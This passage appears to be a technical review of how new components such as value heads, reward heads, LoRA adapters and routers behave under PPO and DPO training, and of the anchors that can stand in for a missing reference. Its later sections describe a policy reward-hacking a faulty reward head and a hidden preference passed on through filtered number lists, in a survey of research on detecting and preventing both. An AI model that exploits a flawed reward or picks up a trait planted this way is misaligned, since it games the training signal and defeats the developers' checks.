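A small example shows the size of the effect. Let the correct answer be $x_1+x_2$, and let the pretrained feature be $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ with $b_1=b_2=1$, which is perfect. The correct head is then 1. In the training data $x_2$ is always 0, so $b_2$ never moves. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ constant, which determines where training ends:

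| Starting head | Final $b_1$ | Final head | Prediction for $x=(0,1)$, where 1 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.27 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 2.85 | 2.85 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. Starting the head at zero does not avoid the problem. A zero head sends no gradient to the features at the first step, much like the zero factor in LoRA, but it soon moves away from zero, and Kumar and colleagues' theorem also covers this case.

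Their remedy is to train the head alone until it fits, and then train the whole model. They tested it on image classifiers, with six training sets and ten test sets that differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of data | Accuracy, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
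| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

On one dataset, training everything at once moved the features by 0.0188 on familiar images and 0.0167 on unfamiliar ones, while training the head first reduced both distances to about 0.001. The advantage of the frozen layers disappeared on the two test sets that closely resembled the training data, as the theory predicts.

There is less evidence for language models. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared a reward model whose pretrained layers stayed frozen with one whose pretrained layers were trained along with a new head. With 8,000 preference pairs, the frozen model was 68.8% accurate on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with 65.1% for the trained model. The two were level on a second unfamiliar test, MT-Bench. With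 40,000 pairs, the trained model was ahead on both tests, and with 400,000 it led by seven points on the first. A random head therefore seems to do harm mainly when data are scarce, and more data can outweigh that harm.

### A critic that is wrong from the start

In PPO, the critic affects the policy through the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better a token turned out than expected. The policy makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. The usual estimate is

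$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t-1}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of a $T$-token response, and $\lambda$ is at most 1. The reward $r_t$ is usually zero until the last token. The value after the last token counts as zero.

In this setting, a constant error is no longer harmless. If the critic is too low by 1 everywhere, the error cancels in every $\delta$ except the last, so the advantage of token $t$ rises by $\lambda^{T-t-1}$. With $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage rises by 1 for the last token, which encourages the model to stop there, and by only 0.006 for a token 100 places earlier.

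In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) describe a critic whose error varied along the response. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics and, following common practice, started the critic from a trained reward model. The model's responses soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The reward came from a rule that checked only the final answer, so it did not favor shorter responses.

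The critic's earlier training explains the bias. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off early. Used as a critic, it produces values that rise as the response grows, which makes each $\delta$ slightly too large. If the value rises by 0.01 per token, the advantage of a token far from the end is inflated by $0.01/(1-0.95)=0.2$, and that of a token with only ten terms left in its sum by 0.08. Yuan and colleagues found that earlier tokens had more inflated advantages, and they attribute the shortening to this. So the failure occurred with a head that was well trained for a different task, not a random one.

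Their main remedy is *value pretraining*. They freeze the policy, let it generate responses, and train the critic on the rewards those responses receive. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, then slowly. They interpret the fast stage as finding the right range and the slow stage as learning which tokens help. After pretraining, the responses no longer collapsed.

On AIME problems, plain PPO scored 5.6%, PPO with value pretraining scored 29.4%, and the full method scored 41.9%. The full method also uses $\lambda=1$ to train the critic and $\lambda=0.95$ for the policy. Pretraining may not account for the entire gain from 5.6% to 29.4%. The 29.4% run has the same AIME and science scores as a run with $\lambda=1$ for the policy, so its policy $\lambda$ may also have differed from plain PPO's.

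More critic pretraining was not always better. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) report a faster collapse with a random critic. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to carry out eight tasks in phone apps, with a total reward per task between 0 and 1. A random critic can predict values well outside that range, and without warm-up the policy collapsed immediately. Training the critic for 30 steps with the policy frozen prevented this.

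Starting the head's weights at zero and its bias at 0.1 also worked, and is a much simpler change. The critic then predicts 0.1 everywhere. Without discounting, every $\delta$ is zero except the last, which is 0.9 after a success and $-0.1$ after a failure. This setting is close to neutral, because the critic acts as a fixed baseline and the actual reward determines the direction of each update. Learning was also faster than with the warm-up, because the policy could start training at once. Beechey and colleagues still recommend adding a warm-up in case the chosen bias is wrong. Their evidence is training curves on tasks that the model could already sometimes complete, where 0.1 was a reasonable guess.

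### Early gradients and the size of the new head

Even a critic trained by regression may start poorly because of how the gradient is split between the head and the layers below it. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) measured this split on a 35-billion-parameter model. The new head has only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten updates.

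With an error $e=V-R$ between the predicted and actual reward, and a loss of $e^2/2$, the gradients are

$$\nabla_v\mathcal L=e\,h,\qquad \nabla_h\mathcal L=e\,v$$

The head's gradient is proportional to the hidden state, and the gradient that enters the lower layers is proportional to the head's weights. A hidden state with 2,048 entries of size 1 has a length of about 45. Shen and colleagues initialize the head's weights with a standard deviation of $1/2049$, so the weight vector starts with a length of about 0.02.

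The imbalance can cause problems under *gradient clipping*, a common safeguard that shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold. Early in training, the average length was about 14, so clipping at the usual threshold of 1 would cut a typical gradient to about 7% of its size, including the small part that belongs to the lower layers. Shen and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to 10.

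The arithmetic is right, but their own ablation doesn't show that clipping matters. Raising the threshold reduced the share of clipped updates from 99.7% to 12.5%, but the critic's final loss was 0.20 in both cases, and also with no clipping. One possible reason is that Adam-type optimizers divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, which cancels most of a steady shrinkage.

The size of the head's initial weights had a clearer effect. Reducing their standard deviation from 0.01 to $1/2049$ lowered the loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45 and the final loss from 0.24 to 0.21. Starting them at zero worked almost as well, with losses of 0.47 and 0.22.

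A critic can also be wrong because its training data lack certain cases. Only 5% of the starting policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 62% for a later policy, so a critic trained only on the starting policy's responses would have very few long, correct examples. Shen and colleagues pretrained one critic on responses from policies of varying strength. Early in reinforcement learning, it made better predictions than a critic pretrained only on the starting policy's responses, though it also had five times as many responses to learn from. The final benchmark averages were close, at 80.8 and 79.9.

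None of these three projects included an active KL penalty to a reference in its stated objective. Such a penalty would have done little about the critic's initial error, because it is zero at the first step, when the critic is least accurate, and it never corrects the critic's predictions. It could only have slowed the policy's response to them.

### A value head trained alongside DPO

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to addressing what happens to a value head during preference training. Its method, SVPO, adds a value head to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The head is one linear layer followed by a tanh, which keeps its output between $-1$ and 1, and it shares all its lower layers with the policy.

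The preference pairs come from a tree search. The model tries many next steps from each partial solution, and the search estimates the value of each step from whether the solutions that pass through it end in correct answers. Each pair contains two next steps for the same partial solution, and the step with the higher estimate wins. In a warm-up, the model learns to imitate correct solutions while the head learns, by squared error, to predict the search's estimates. Preference training then minimizes three losses together:

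$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma(m)+\max(0,\ \gamma-\Delta V)+\big(m-\mathrm{sg}[\Delta V]\big)^2$$

Here $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin, with the warmed-up model as the reference, and $\Delta V$ is the winner's value minus the loser's. The middle term is a hinge loss that trains the head to value the winner at least $\gamma$ above the loser. The last term pulls $m$ towards $\Delta V$. The operator sg blocks the gradient through $\Delta V$, so this term does not pull $\Delta V$ towards $m$.

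The head therefore anchors the policy. DPO alone keeps widening the margin when the labels are unanimous, but the squared term gives the margin a finite target, as IPO does. If $\Delta V=0.5$, the first and last terms together are lowest at $m=0.67$, which at $\beta=0.1$ puts the policy's log-probability gap 6.7 nats above the reference's. Since $\Delta V$ can't exceed 2, the policy's gap settles at most about 21 nats above the reference's.

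Removing the tie lowered the policy's accuracy by 0.9 to 2.1 points on four mathematics tests, so the tie helps a little. *Towards Stepwise Domain Knowledge-Driven Reasoning Optimization and Reflection Improvement* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system for legal exam questions that keeps the same tie but gives it a weight of only 0.001. The paper includes no run without the tie.

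The ablation of the head's own losses is more revealing. Chen and colleagues use the head to guide a beam search, which generates several candidate steps at a time and keeps those with the highest values. The table gives accuracy when the search keeps one or three partial solutions. The problems in GaoKao2023 are harder than those in GSM8K.

| Training of the head | GSM8K, keep 1 | GSM8K, keep 3 | GaoKao2023, keep 1 | GaoKao2023, keep 3 |
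|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and hinge loss | 85.9% | 86.5% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Regression only | 85.4% | 85.2% | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Hinge loss only | 83.8% | 82.1% | 52.2% | 45.7% |

Keeping more partial solutions helps with the full method, as expected, but hurts without regression. This is because a pairwise loss doesn't determine the constant added to the scores of all continuations of the same text. A search that keeps one partial solution compares only steps that continue the same text, so the constant cancels. A search that keeps three also compares steps that continue different texts, whose constants may differ. For example, if the best continuation of one text is worth 0.6 and the best continuation of another is worth 0.2, errors of $-0.3$ and $+0.3$ reverse their order.

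With the hinge loss alone and three partial solutions in the search, the model scored below the 47.1% that the full SVPO policy reached on GaoKao2023 without a value head. Removing the regression also removed the head's warm-up, so part of the overall drop may come from starting the head at random. But a random start alone wouldn't explain why the wider search did worse than the narrow one. All these runs kept DPO's reference policy, which did not supply the missing scale.

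### Protecting the layers that a reward head shares

Yang and colleagues take a different approach, which they call the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM). When developers turn a language model into a reward model, they normally discard the layer that predicts the next token. GRM keeps that layer and trains it on the same hidden states as the reward head:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{reward}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathrm{text}}$$

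The text loss is meant to keep the hidden states from changing arbitrarily to suit a new head, since they must still support text generation. Its weight $\alpha$ is only 0.01, but the loss itself is large. Its simplest form is $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x))$ with $\beta=0.1$, which is almost exactly 20 for a response with a log-probability of $-200$. After weighting, it contributes 0.2 to the total loss, compared with about 0.69 from the reward loss at the start of training.

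They tried three text losses: DPO with the base model as the reference, the same loss without a reference, and the language-modelling loss on the preferred response. The table shows the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on 40,000 pairs. HHH tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Both HHH and MT-Bench differ from the training data.

| Text loss | Familiar data | HHH | MT-Bench |
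|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| DPO with a reference | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.3% |
| DPO without a reference | 71.4% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| Language modelling | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

All three losses helped, and the one with a reference helped least. But with 400,000 pairs, all three scored 79% to 80% on HHH, compared with 73.4% for an ordinary reward model. This is one of the few direct comparisons of a loss with and without a reference in a model with a new component, and it provides no evidence that the reference protects the shared layers.

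The language-modelling loss rises whenever the preferred response becomes less likely, whereas both DPO losses depend only on differences between responses. That may be why the language-modelling loss worked best, but it doesn't explain why dropping the reference from DPO helped.

The GRM models in the table have a two-layer head and the ordinary reward model a linear one, which could account for some of the gain but not all of it. With a linear head, a 7-billion-parameter GRM trained on 40,000 pairs still scored 78.3 on RewardBench, a broader test, compared with 68.2 for the ordinary model. The DPO loss without a reference model was less reliable on RewardBench. With a linear head on the 2-billion-parameter model, it scored 61.7, below the ordinary model's 64.5. Because these tests measure accuracy and not hidden states, they can't rule out that the text loss helps partly by teaching the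 model more about the data.

Later work offers partial support. Liu and colleagues train a policy and a value head on shared layers, using DPO, regression and a language-modelling loss on the preferred solution. They included the language-modelling loss because DPO can lower the probability of the preferred solution along with that of the rejected one. Removing it lowered the average accuracy of their Qwen model from 64.8% to 61.4%. Their tests measure the model's answers, so they don't show whether the loss protected the value head. Shen and colleagues protect part of the network more directly, by freezing the attention layers and the expert router while they pretrain the critic.

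### Error in the head and exploitation by the policy

In the collapses that Yuan and Beechey describe, the model got worse even by the measure it was training on, so these were not cases of reward hacking. Errors in the critic had misdirected the policy's updates, and correcting the critic solved the problem. A faulty reward head, by contrast, can lead to reward hacking, because its output is the training score and the policy can raise that score by exploiting the fault.

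The fault does more harm the harder the policy optimizes against it. Suppose a reward head rates all responses equally, except that it gives 5 points too many to one odd kind, which makes up one response in a thousand. The error would hardly show on a test of recorded pairs. But a developer who samples 405 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will get the odd kind a third of the time. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ multiplies the odd kind's probability by $e^{5/\beta}$ before rescaling. Its share rises to 13% with $\beta=1$ and to practically 100% with $\beta=0.1$.

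A strong enough penalty for diverging from the reference policy can limit how far the policy exploits a faulty value head, but it doesn't repair the head.

Yang and colleagues tested the other option, improving the head and leaving the policy free. They used an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge, labeled 20,000 pairs with it, and trained new 2- and 7-billion-parameter reward models on those labels. They then optimized against the new models and scored the results with the judge. When they picked the best of up to 405 responses, the 7-billion-parameter GRM raised the judge's score by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for an ordinary reward model.

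PPO exploited the reward models more strongly. With ordinary reward models, the judge's score began to fall early in training while the training score kept rising. With GRM, both scores rose. All these runs set the KL penalty to zero, so the difference came from the reward model and not from a reference policy. GRM also remained effective when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The judge is a model trained on data from the same collection, so the experiment measures agreement with that judge and only indirectly with people.

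SVPO puts less of this pressure on its value head during training, because the policy learns from recorded steps and does not search for text that the head overrates. The pressure returns when beam search selects steps by the head's scores. The more candidates the search compares, the more likely it is to find one that the head has scored too highly.

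## Substitutes for a missing reference

When the reference policy has nothing to compare a new component with, developers can hold the component's weights near a target, the whole model's output near an older model's, or the component's internal choices near earlier ones. They can also limit how much the component trains.

### Pulling the weights towards a target

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, designed a penalty for networks that mix old and new parts. They took pretrained image classifiers, replaced the last layer with a new random one, and fine-tuned the result. Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, including pretrained weights whose values carry information. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), separates the two groups:

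$$\Omega(w)=\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\|w_{\mathrm{old}}-w_{\mathrm{old}}^{0}\|^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|w_{\mathrm{new}}\|^2$$

Here $w_{\mathrm{old}}^0$ contains the pretrained values, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the two strengths (this $\beta$ is unrelated to DPO's). The table compares the penalty with ordinary weight decay. The last two columns show how many points of accuracy the network lost on its original task, measured with the original last layer put back.

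| New task | Accuracy, weight decay | Accuracy, L2-SP | Loss on old task, weight decay | Loss on old task, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

Freezing the first layers improved fine-tuning with weight decay considerably, but no choice of frozen layers beat L2-SP on the whole network.

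This is strong evidence for anchoring the old weights, at least in image classifiers, but weaker evidence for anchoring the new layer. A mild pull towards zero helped the new layer, and cross-validation chose $\beta=0.01$ every time. But all the penalties in the comparison pull that layer towards zero, so the experiments don't show whether another target would have worked better.

Zero is a sensible target for a LoRA update because $BA=0$ recovers the original model. A penalty on $\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2$ also distinguishes between adapters that produce identical outputs. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves $BA$ unchanged but usually raises the penalty a great deal, so the penalty favors factors of similar size. One drawback is that it pulls both factors towards zero, and if both reached zero, neither would receive a gradient.

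Zero weights can be a reasonable starting point for a value head, as in the critic of Beechey and colleagues, but they aren't a reasonable anchor for a reward head. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the best policy depends on the reward divided by the KL coefficient, so a weight penalty that halves the reward head's output has the same effect as doubling that coefficient. Adding weight decay to the head can therefore change how far the policy moves from the reference, which a developer may not expect.

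Weight decay pulls a router's weights toward zero, which is a poor target if the router makes hard choices. In a router without a bias, dividing all the weights by 10 divides every score by 10 and leaves their order unchanged. If such a router sends every token to the same expert, shrinking its weights this way won't change that unless they reach exactly zero, where the experts tie. Weight decay has more effect in a soft mixture. If two experts score 4 and 0, their mixture weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and halving the scores makes them 0.88 and 0.12. So weight decay can prevent extreme concentration, but it contains no information about which expert suits which token.

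An alternative is to pull new weights towards their random starting values. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes this, under the name L2 Init, for networks that gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks as they train on a series of them. Weights that no longer affect the loss drift back to their starting values, from which they can learn again. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) found that this worked better than a pull towards zero for an image classifier that kept learning as new data arrived. For LoRA, such a penalty would hold $B$ near zero and $A$ near its random start, so the two factors would not both vanish.

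However, keeping a component easy to train doesn't necessarily keep it good at its job. *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes a method that preserves only the overall distribution of the weights and lets individual weights move, because their initial values contain no knowledge of the task. Pulling a new router towards random values would preserve random preferences among experts. A better target is the router's state after a supervised warm-up, when its weights contain some knowledge of the task.

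### A finite minimum, or an early stop

The earlier one-parameter example shows what a weight penalty adds to a preference loss. A single parameter $w$ equals the margin, and training now minimizes

$$\log(1+e^{-w})+\frac{c}{2}\,w^2$$

The derivative is zero where $c\,w\,(1+e^{w})=1$. The minimum is at $w\approx1.63$ for $c=0.1$ and at $w\approx3.36$ for $c=0.01$. Without the penalty, $w$ keeps growing. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these two margins correspond to preference rates of 84% and 97%, so the penalty in effect treats a unanimous label as a slightly divided one.

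The value a parameter is pulled towards matters as much as the strength of the pull. Suppose $w$ is a pretrained parameter that starts at 2, and the preference data favor a larger value. With $c=0.1$, a pull towards zero, as in weight decay, lowers $w$ to 1.63, while a pull towards 2, as in L2-SP, lets it settle at 2.66.

Limiting training can have the same result. Starting from zero under gradient flow, the unpenalized parameter reaches 1.63 at time 5.7 and 3.36 at about time 31, so stopping at those times gives the same two values. Freezing a component is the extreme case, equivalent to an infinitely strong pull towards its current weights.

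In a real model, one stopping time has to suit every component, but components change at different speeds. The router in *MiMo-V2.6* lost its load balance within 20 steps. Stopping early enough to protect such a router may end training before the rest of the model has learned much, so freezing the router or giving it a lower learning rate is more practical.

### Holding the outputs near those of an older model

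Unlike the reference ratio inside DPO, an explicit penalty on outputs pulls the model back towards the reference. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives the version for supervised fine-tuning (SFT):

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{SFT}}+\beta\,\mathbb E_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

A developer could add the same term to a preference loss. The term requires only an older model that gives some probability to everything the new model may write, so the reference doesn't need a counterpart to the new component.

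The order of the two models in the KL divergence determines what it measures. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains that $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ measures whether the trained model now produces text that is unlikely under the reference. The opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$, measures whether the trained model is still likely to produce the text that the reference was likely to produce.

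For a control token, this choice could determine whether the penalty prevents mode collapse. Suppose the reference uses long reasoning half the time and answers directly the other half. The table gives both divergences, in nats, as the trained model stops using long reasoning.

| Probability of long reasoning | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$ |
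|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.01% | 0.69 | 3.91 |

The usual penalty never exceeds 0.69 nats, which is why it could do so little against the collapse in *Thinkless*. With the order of its arguments reversed, the penalty has no upper limit, but it also discourages dropping a mode, even a useless one.

Output penalties can also block learning that the developer wants. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tested ways to stop fine-tuning on a narrow task from making a model misbehave more broadly. A KL penalty significantly reduced the broad misbehavior, but it prevented meaningful learning on a dataset whose harder problems use logic far from the model's usual interpretation. Mixing carefully selected safety examples into the training data worked best overall, and as little as 5% extra data gave good results.

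The text loss in Yang and colleagues' reward models is another anchor that works through outputs.

### Holding the choices a router makes

An anchor on the routing probabilities themselves can catch changes that leave the text the same.

In *ReMoE*, Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2026) report a rare experiment that removes only such an anchor. They wanted a mixture-of-experts model to reuse the same experts from one token to the next, so that a small device loads fewer of them from storage. They trained only the routers of a 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using next-token prediction plus losses that reward reuse. A KL penalty kept each router's probabilities close to those of a frozen copy of that router.

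| Training of the routers | Experts reused from the previous token | Variation in load | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse losses with the anchor | 34.5% | 0.161 | 3.228 |
| Reuse losses without the anchor | 38.8% | 0.211 | 3.263 |

Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text, so lower is better. The anchor kept the load more even and the predictions slightly better, but reduced reuse somewhat. The effects are modest, and the routers were not newly added.

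In a further run with neither the anchor nor the reuse losses, the variation in load was 0.039, about the same as the 0.041 before training. The routers therefore became unbalanced because a loss rewarded concentration, and the anchor only limited the effect. This fits the third view, that the loss matters more than the missing reference.

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, anchored routing to protect a model's safety training. They fine-tuned models with LoRA on 5,000 ordinary task examples plus 500 harmful ones, and occasionally added a training step that pulled the routing of 100 harmful requests back to the original model's. For OLMoE on a summarization task, these steps cut the share of unsafe answers to a separate set of harmful requests from 62% to 5%, while the task score fell only from 49.3 to 48.9. On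 a database task, they cut the share of unsafe answers from 64% to 17%.

Zhu and colleagues give the frozen router the same current hidden state as the trained one, so their penalty measures only the effect of changes in the router's weights. Kim and colleagues compare current routing with routing recorded from the original model, so their penalty also measures the effect of drift in the hidden states. A developer worried about that drift needs Kim and colleagues' design.

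An anchor can only be as good as the state it preserves. Kim and colleagues started from a model that gave no unsafe answers on their test, so its routes were worth preserving. Liang and colleagues made a fine-tuned OLMoE less safe by restoring its original routes, but they used prompts that the original model often handled badly, so the two results don't conflict.

Other studies of pretrained routers offer partial support. *PR2* (2026) measured how often stored routes still matched the router's current choices at the end of reinforcement learning. They matched exactly in 76.9% of cases with plain GRPO, in 88.8% when training replayed the recorded routes, and in more than 91% when it also predicted how the router would change. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that changes the experts but barely affects the routing.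 After training on general instructions, a model tuned this way kept more of its mathematical ability than one tuned the ordinary way. The two methods differ in several ways, so the stable routing may not be the cause.

*LoRA-Mixer* (2025) trains new routers over LoRA modules with a loss that needs no reference. It reports that a balancing loss alone made the router use all the modules about equally, whatever the input. It adds an entropy term that discourages near-equal weights on the modules for individual tokens, so that the router can favor some modules for each token while keeping their overall use balanced.

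Developers can also anchor the hidden states that a component reads. In *ECHO*, Li and colleagues prevented collapse by excluding the shared offset from the loss and penalizing it separately. Adding a reference to the same loss had not prevented collapse.

### A frozen copy of the router in a DPO-style loss

The most direct substitute for a missing reference is a frozen copy of the component itself. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a router this way in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. They first looked for tokens where a pretrained router chooses badly. Using correct solutions to hard mathematics problems, they compared the router's choice in the last layer of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with 32 other sets of eight experts. On the 7% of tokens that were hardest for the model, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, below the 3% expected from random guessing.

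They then trained only that one router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. For each token that the model predicted poorly, they sampled alternative sets of experts, ran each one, and kept the set $r^+$ that gave the correct next token the highest probability. The router's current choice was the losing set $r^-$. If no alternative did better, the token contributed nothing. The loss on each remaining token is

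$$\ell=-\Delta\,\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^+\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(r^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(r^-\mid h)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained router, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its frozen original, and $h$ is the hidden state. The log-probability of a set is the sum of its experts' log-probabilities. $\Delta$ is the improvement in next-token loss, so larger improvements count more. Unlike the FusionRoute loss, this loss includes the probability of the routing choice.

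The trained router did slightly better on two sets of competition problems, both in the Qwen3 model and in a 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model. Yoon and colleagues gave each model 160 attempts per problem and estimated the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. The trained router scored higher at most values of $K$, and for some of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap. They present this as a check that better routes can be found, not as a recommended training method. Each model had only one training run, so the intervals don't include variation between runs.

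The routing measurements are mixed too. When the researchers held the text fixed, the router's choice was the best of the 33 on 1.9% of the hardest tokens, up from 0.6%. But the average probability it gave those tokens fell from 37.5% to 35.0%, possibly because the update also changed which tokens counted as hardest.

No run omitted the reference, but a short calculation suggests that removing it would have made little difference. Because both sets contain the same number of experts, the softmax denominators and any shared experts cancel. If the sets differ in a single expert, the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the gap between those two experts' scores. With $\beta=0.1$, widening the gap by 2 gives a margin of 0.2 and lowers the gradient weight only from 0.50 to 0.45. The gap would have to widen by about 46 before the weight fell below 1%, and a far smaller change is usually enough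 to switch experts.

How the training data were built probably protected the router more. The losing set is always the router's current choice, so a token stops contributing once the sampling finds nothing better. Each comparison also concerns the router's actual job, unlike FusionRoute's preference pairs. A developer could use the same design for a new router, but would have to warm up the router first, because a frozen copy of a randomly initialized router preserves nothing useful.

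### When a tighter anchor strengthens a hidden bias

All these anchors limit how far a model moves. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence against assuming that a tighter anchor is safer.

In one experiment, researchers told a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that it loves cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same model on the remaining lists. After full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples, the model named the cat as its favorite animal in 3% of its answers. With a rank-1 LoRA adapter, it did so in 87%. Transfer of the preference fell steadily as the adapter's rank rose from 1 to 256.

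Weight penalties had a similar effect. With 10,000 examples, a rank-128 adapter picked up none of the bias without a penalty, but it named the cat in 78% of answers with a squared penalty on its factors and in 80% with a penalty on their absolute values. The squared penalty also reduced the effective number of directions in the update from about 37 to 1.4.

That reduction has a mathematical explanation. For a given update $BA$, the smallest possible value of the penalty $\tfrac12(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2)$ is the sum of the update's singular values, which measure its size in each direction. An update with one singular value of 5 has a minimum penalty of 5, while an update of the same overall length with 25 singular values of 1 has a minimum penalty of 25. So the penalty favors one change that helps on every example over many small changes that each fit a few. Feng and colleagues suggest that a fondness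 for cats is such a simple change.

A third experiment used DPO, with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model as both teacher and student. The researchers picked pairs from ordinary preference datasets according to the score

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x,s)}{\pi(y_l\mid x,s)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$$

where $s$ is the instruction "You really love owls." They also corrected for length and kept the highest-scoring pairs. Without that correction, the score is the DPO margin, divided by $\beta$, of the owl-loving model with the plain model as the reference. The selected pairs are therefore ones on which a model that simply became fond of owls would already have a lower loss.

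They measured how often the trained model put owls in its short stories. On 15,000 pairs from one dataset, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the bias toward owls in every adapter and under full fine-tuning. At $\beta=0.02$, the models barely acquired it. A larger $\beta$ normally ties the model more closely to the reference, so here the closer tie came with more of the unwanted trait.

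The effect has limits. At $\beta=0.64$, some or all of the increase disappeared, while accuracy on unseen preference pairs kept improving. Weight penalties hardly changed full fine-tuning. A more complex trait, answering in French when a question contains a woman's name, transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 rather than at rank 1. With 500,000 lists of numbers, the preference for cats transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning, so a loose anchor does not prevent transfer when there is enough data.

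Feng and colleagues also report each setting at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which favors strong effects. When they instead chose the rate by the loss on unseen number lists, transfer still fell with rank for cats and dolphins but was low at every rank for owls and dogs. A developer who tunes the learning rate in the usual way might therefore see much less of the bias.

These results are compatible with the finding that a KL penalty reduces broad misbehavior, since the two studies used different penalties and looked for different side effects. But they show that closeness to the starting point is a poor measure of safety when the unwanted change is small and simple. A rank-1 adapter with a neutral setting is among the best-anchored components a developer can add, yet it absorbed the most bias from the number lists. Developers who tighten an anchor should therefore also test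 the model on subjects unrelated to the training data.

### Which anchors developers have tried

The ratings in the table concern how well the evidence isolates the effect of the anchor, not how well the finished model performed.

| Component | Anchor | Source | Evidence for the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Reference with the vector switched off | Cao and colleagues | Weak: no matching run without the reference |
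| LoRA adapter | Reference with the adapter switched off | Lee and colleagues | Weak: every run kept the reference |
| LoRA adapter | Control of the shared hidden-state offset | Li and colleagues, *ECHO* | Strong against collapse onto one token |
| LoRA adapter | Low rank or a weight penalty | Feng and colleagues | Strong evidence that it can amplify a simple hidden bias |
| New router | Supervised routing loss, with no preference gradient | Xiong and colleagues | Weak: no measurements of the failure it prevents |
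| New router | Balancing loss with an entropy term | *LoRA-Mixer* | Weak: no preference training |
| Pretrained router | Freezing | *MiMo-V2.6* | Strong for load balance, in reinforcement learning |
| Pretrained router | Replayed or predicted routes | *PR2* | Moderate: less routing drift, in reinforcement learning |
| Pretrained router | KL penalty towards the original routing | Zhu and colleagues; Kim and colleagues | Moderate: direct comparisons, but no preference pairs |
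| Pretrained router | Frozen copy in a DPO-style loss | Yoon and colleagues | Weak: no run without the frozen copy |
| Control token | Fixed share of the gradient | *Thinkless* | Moderate: collapse stopped, in reinforcement learning |
| Tool token | Penalty towards a vector built from the tool's name | TokenLearning | Moderate: better accuracy, in supervised training |
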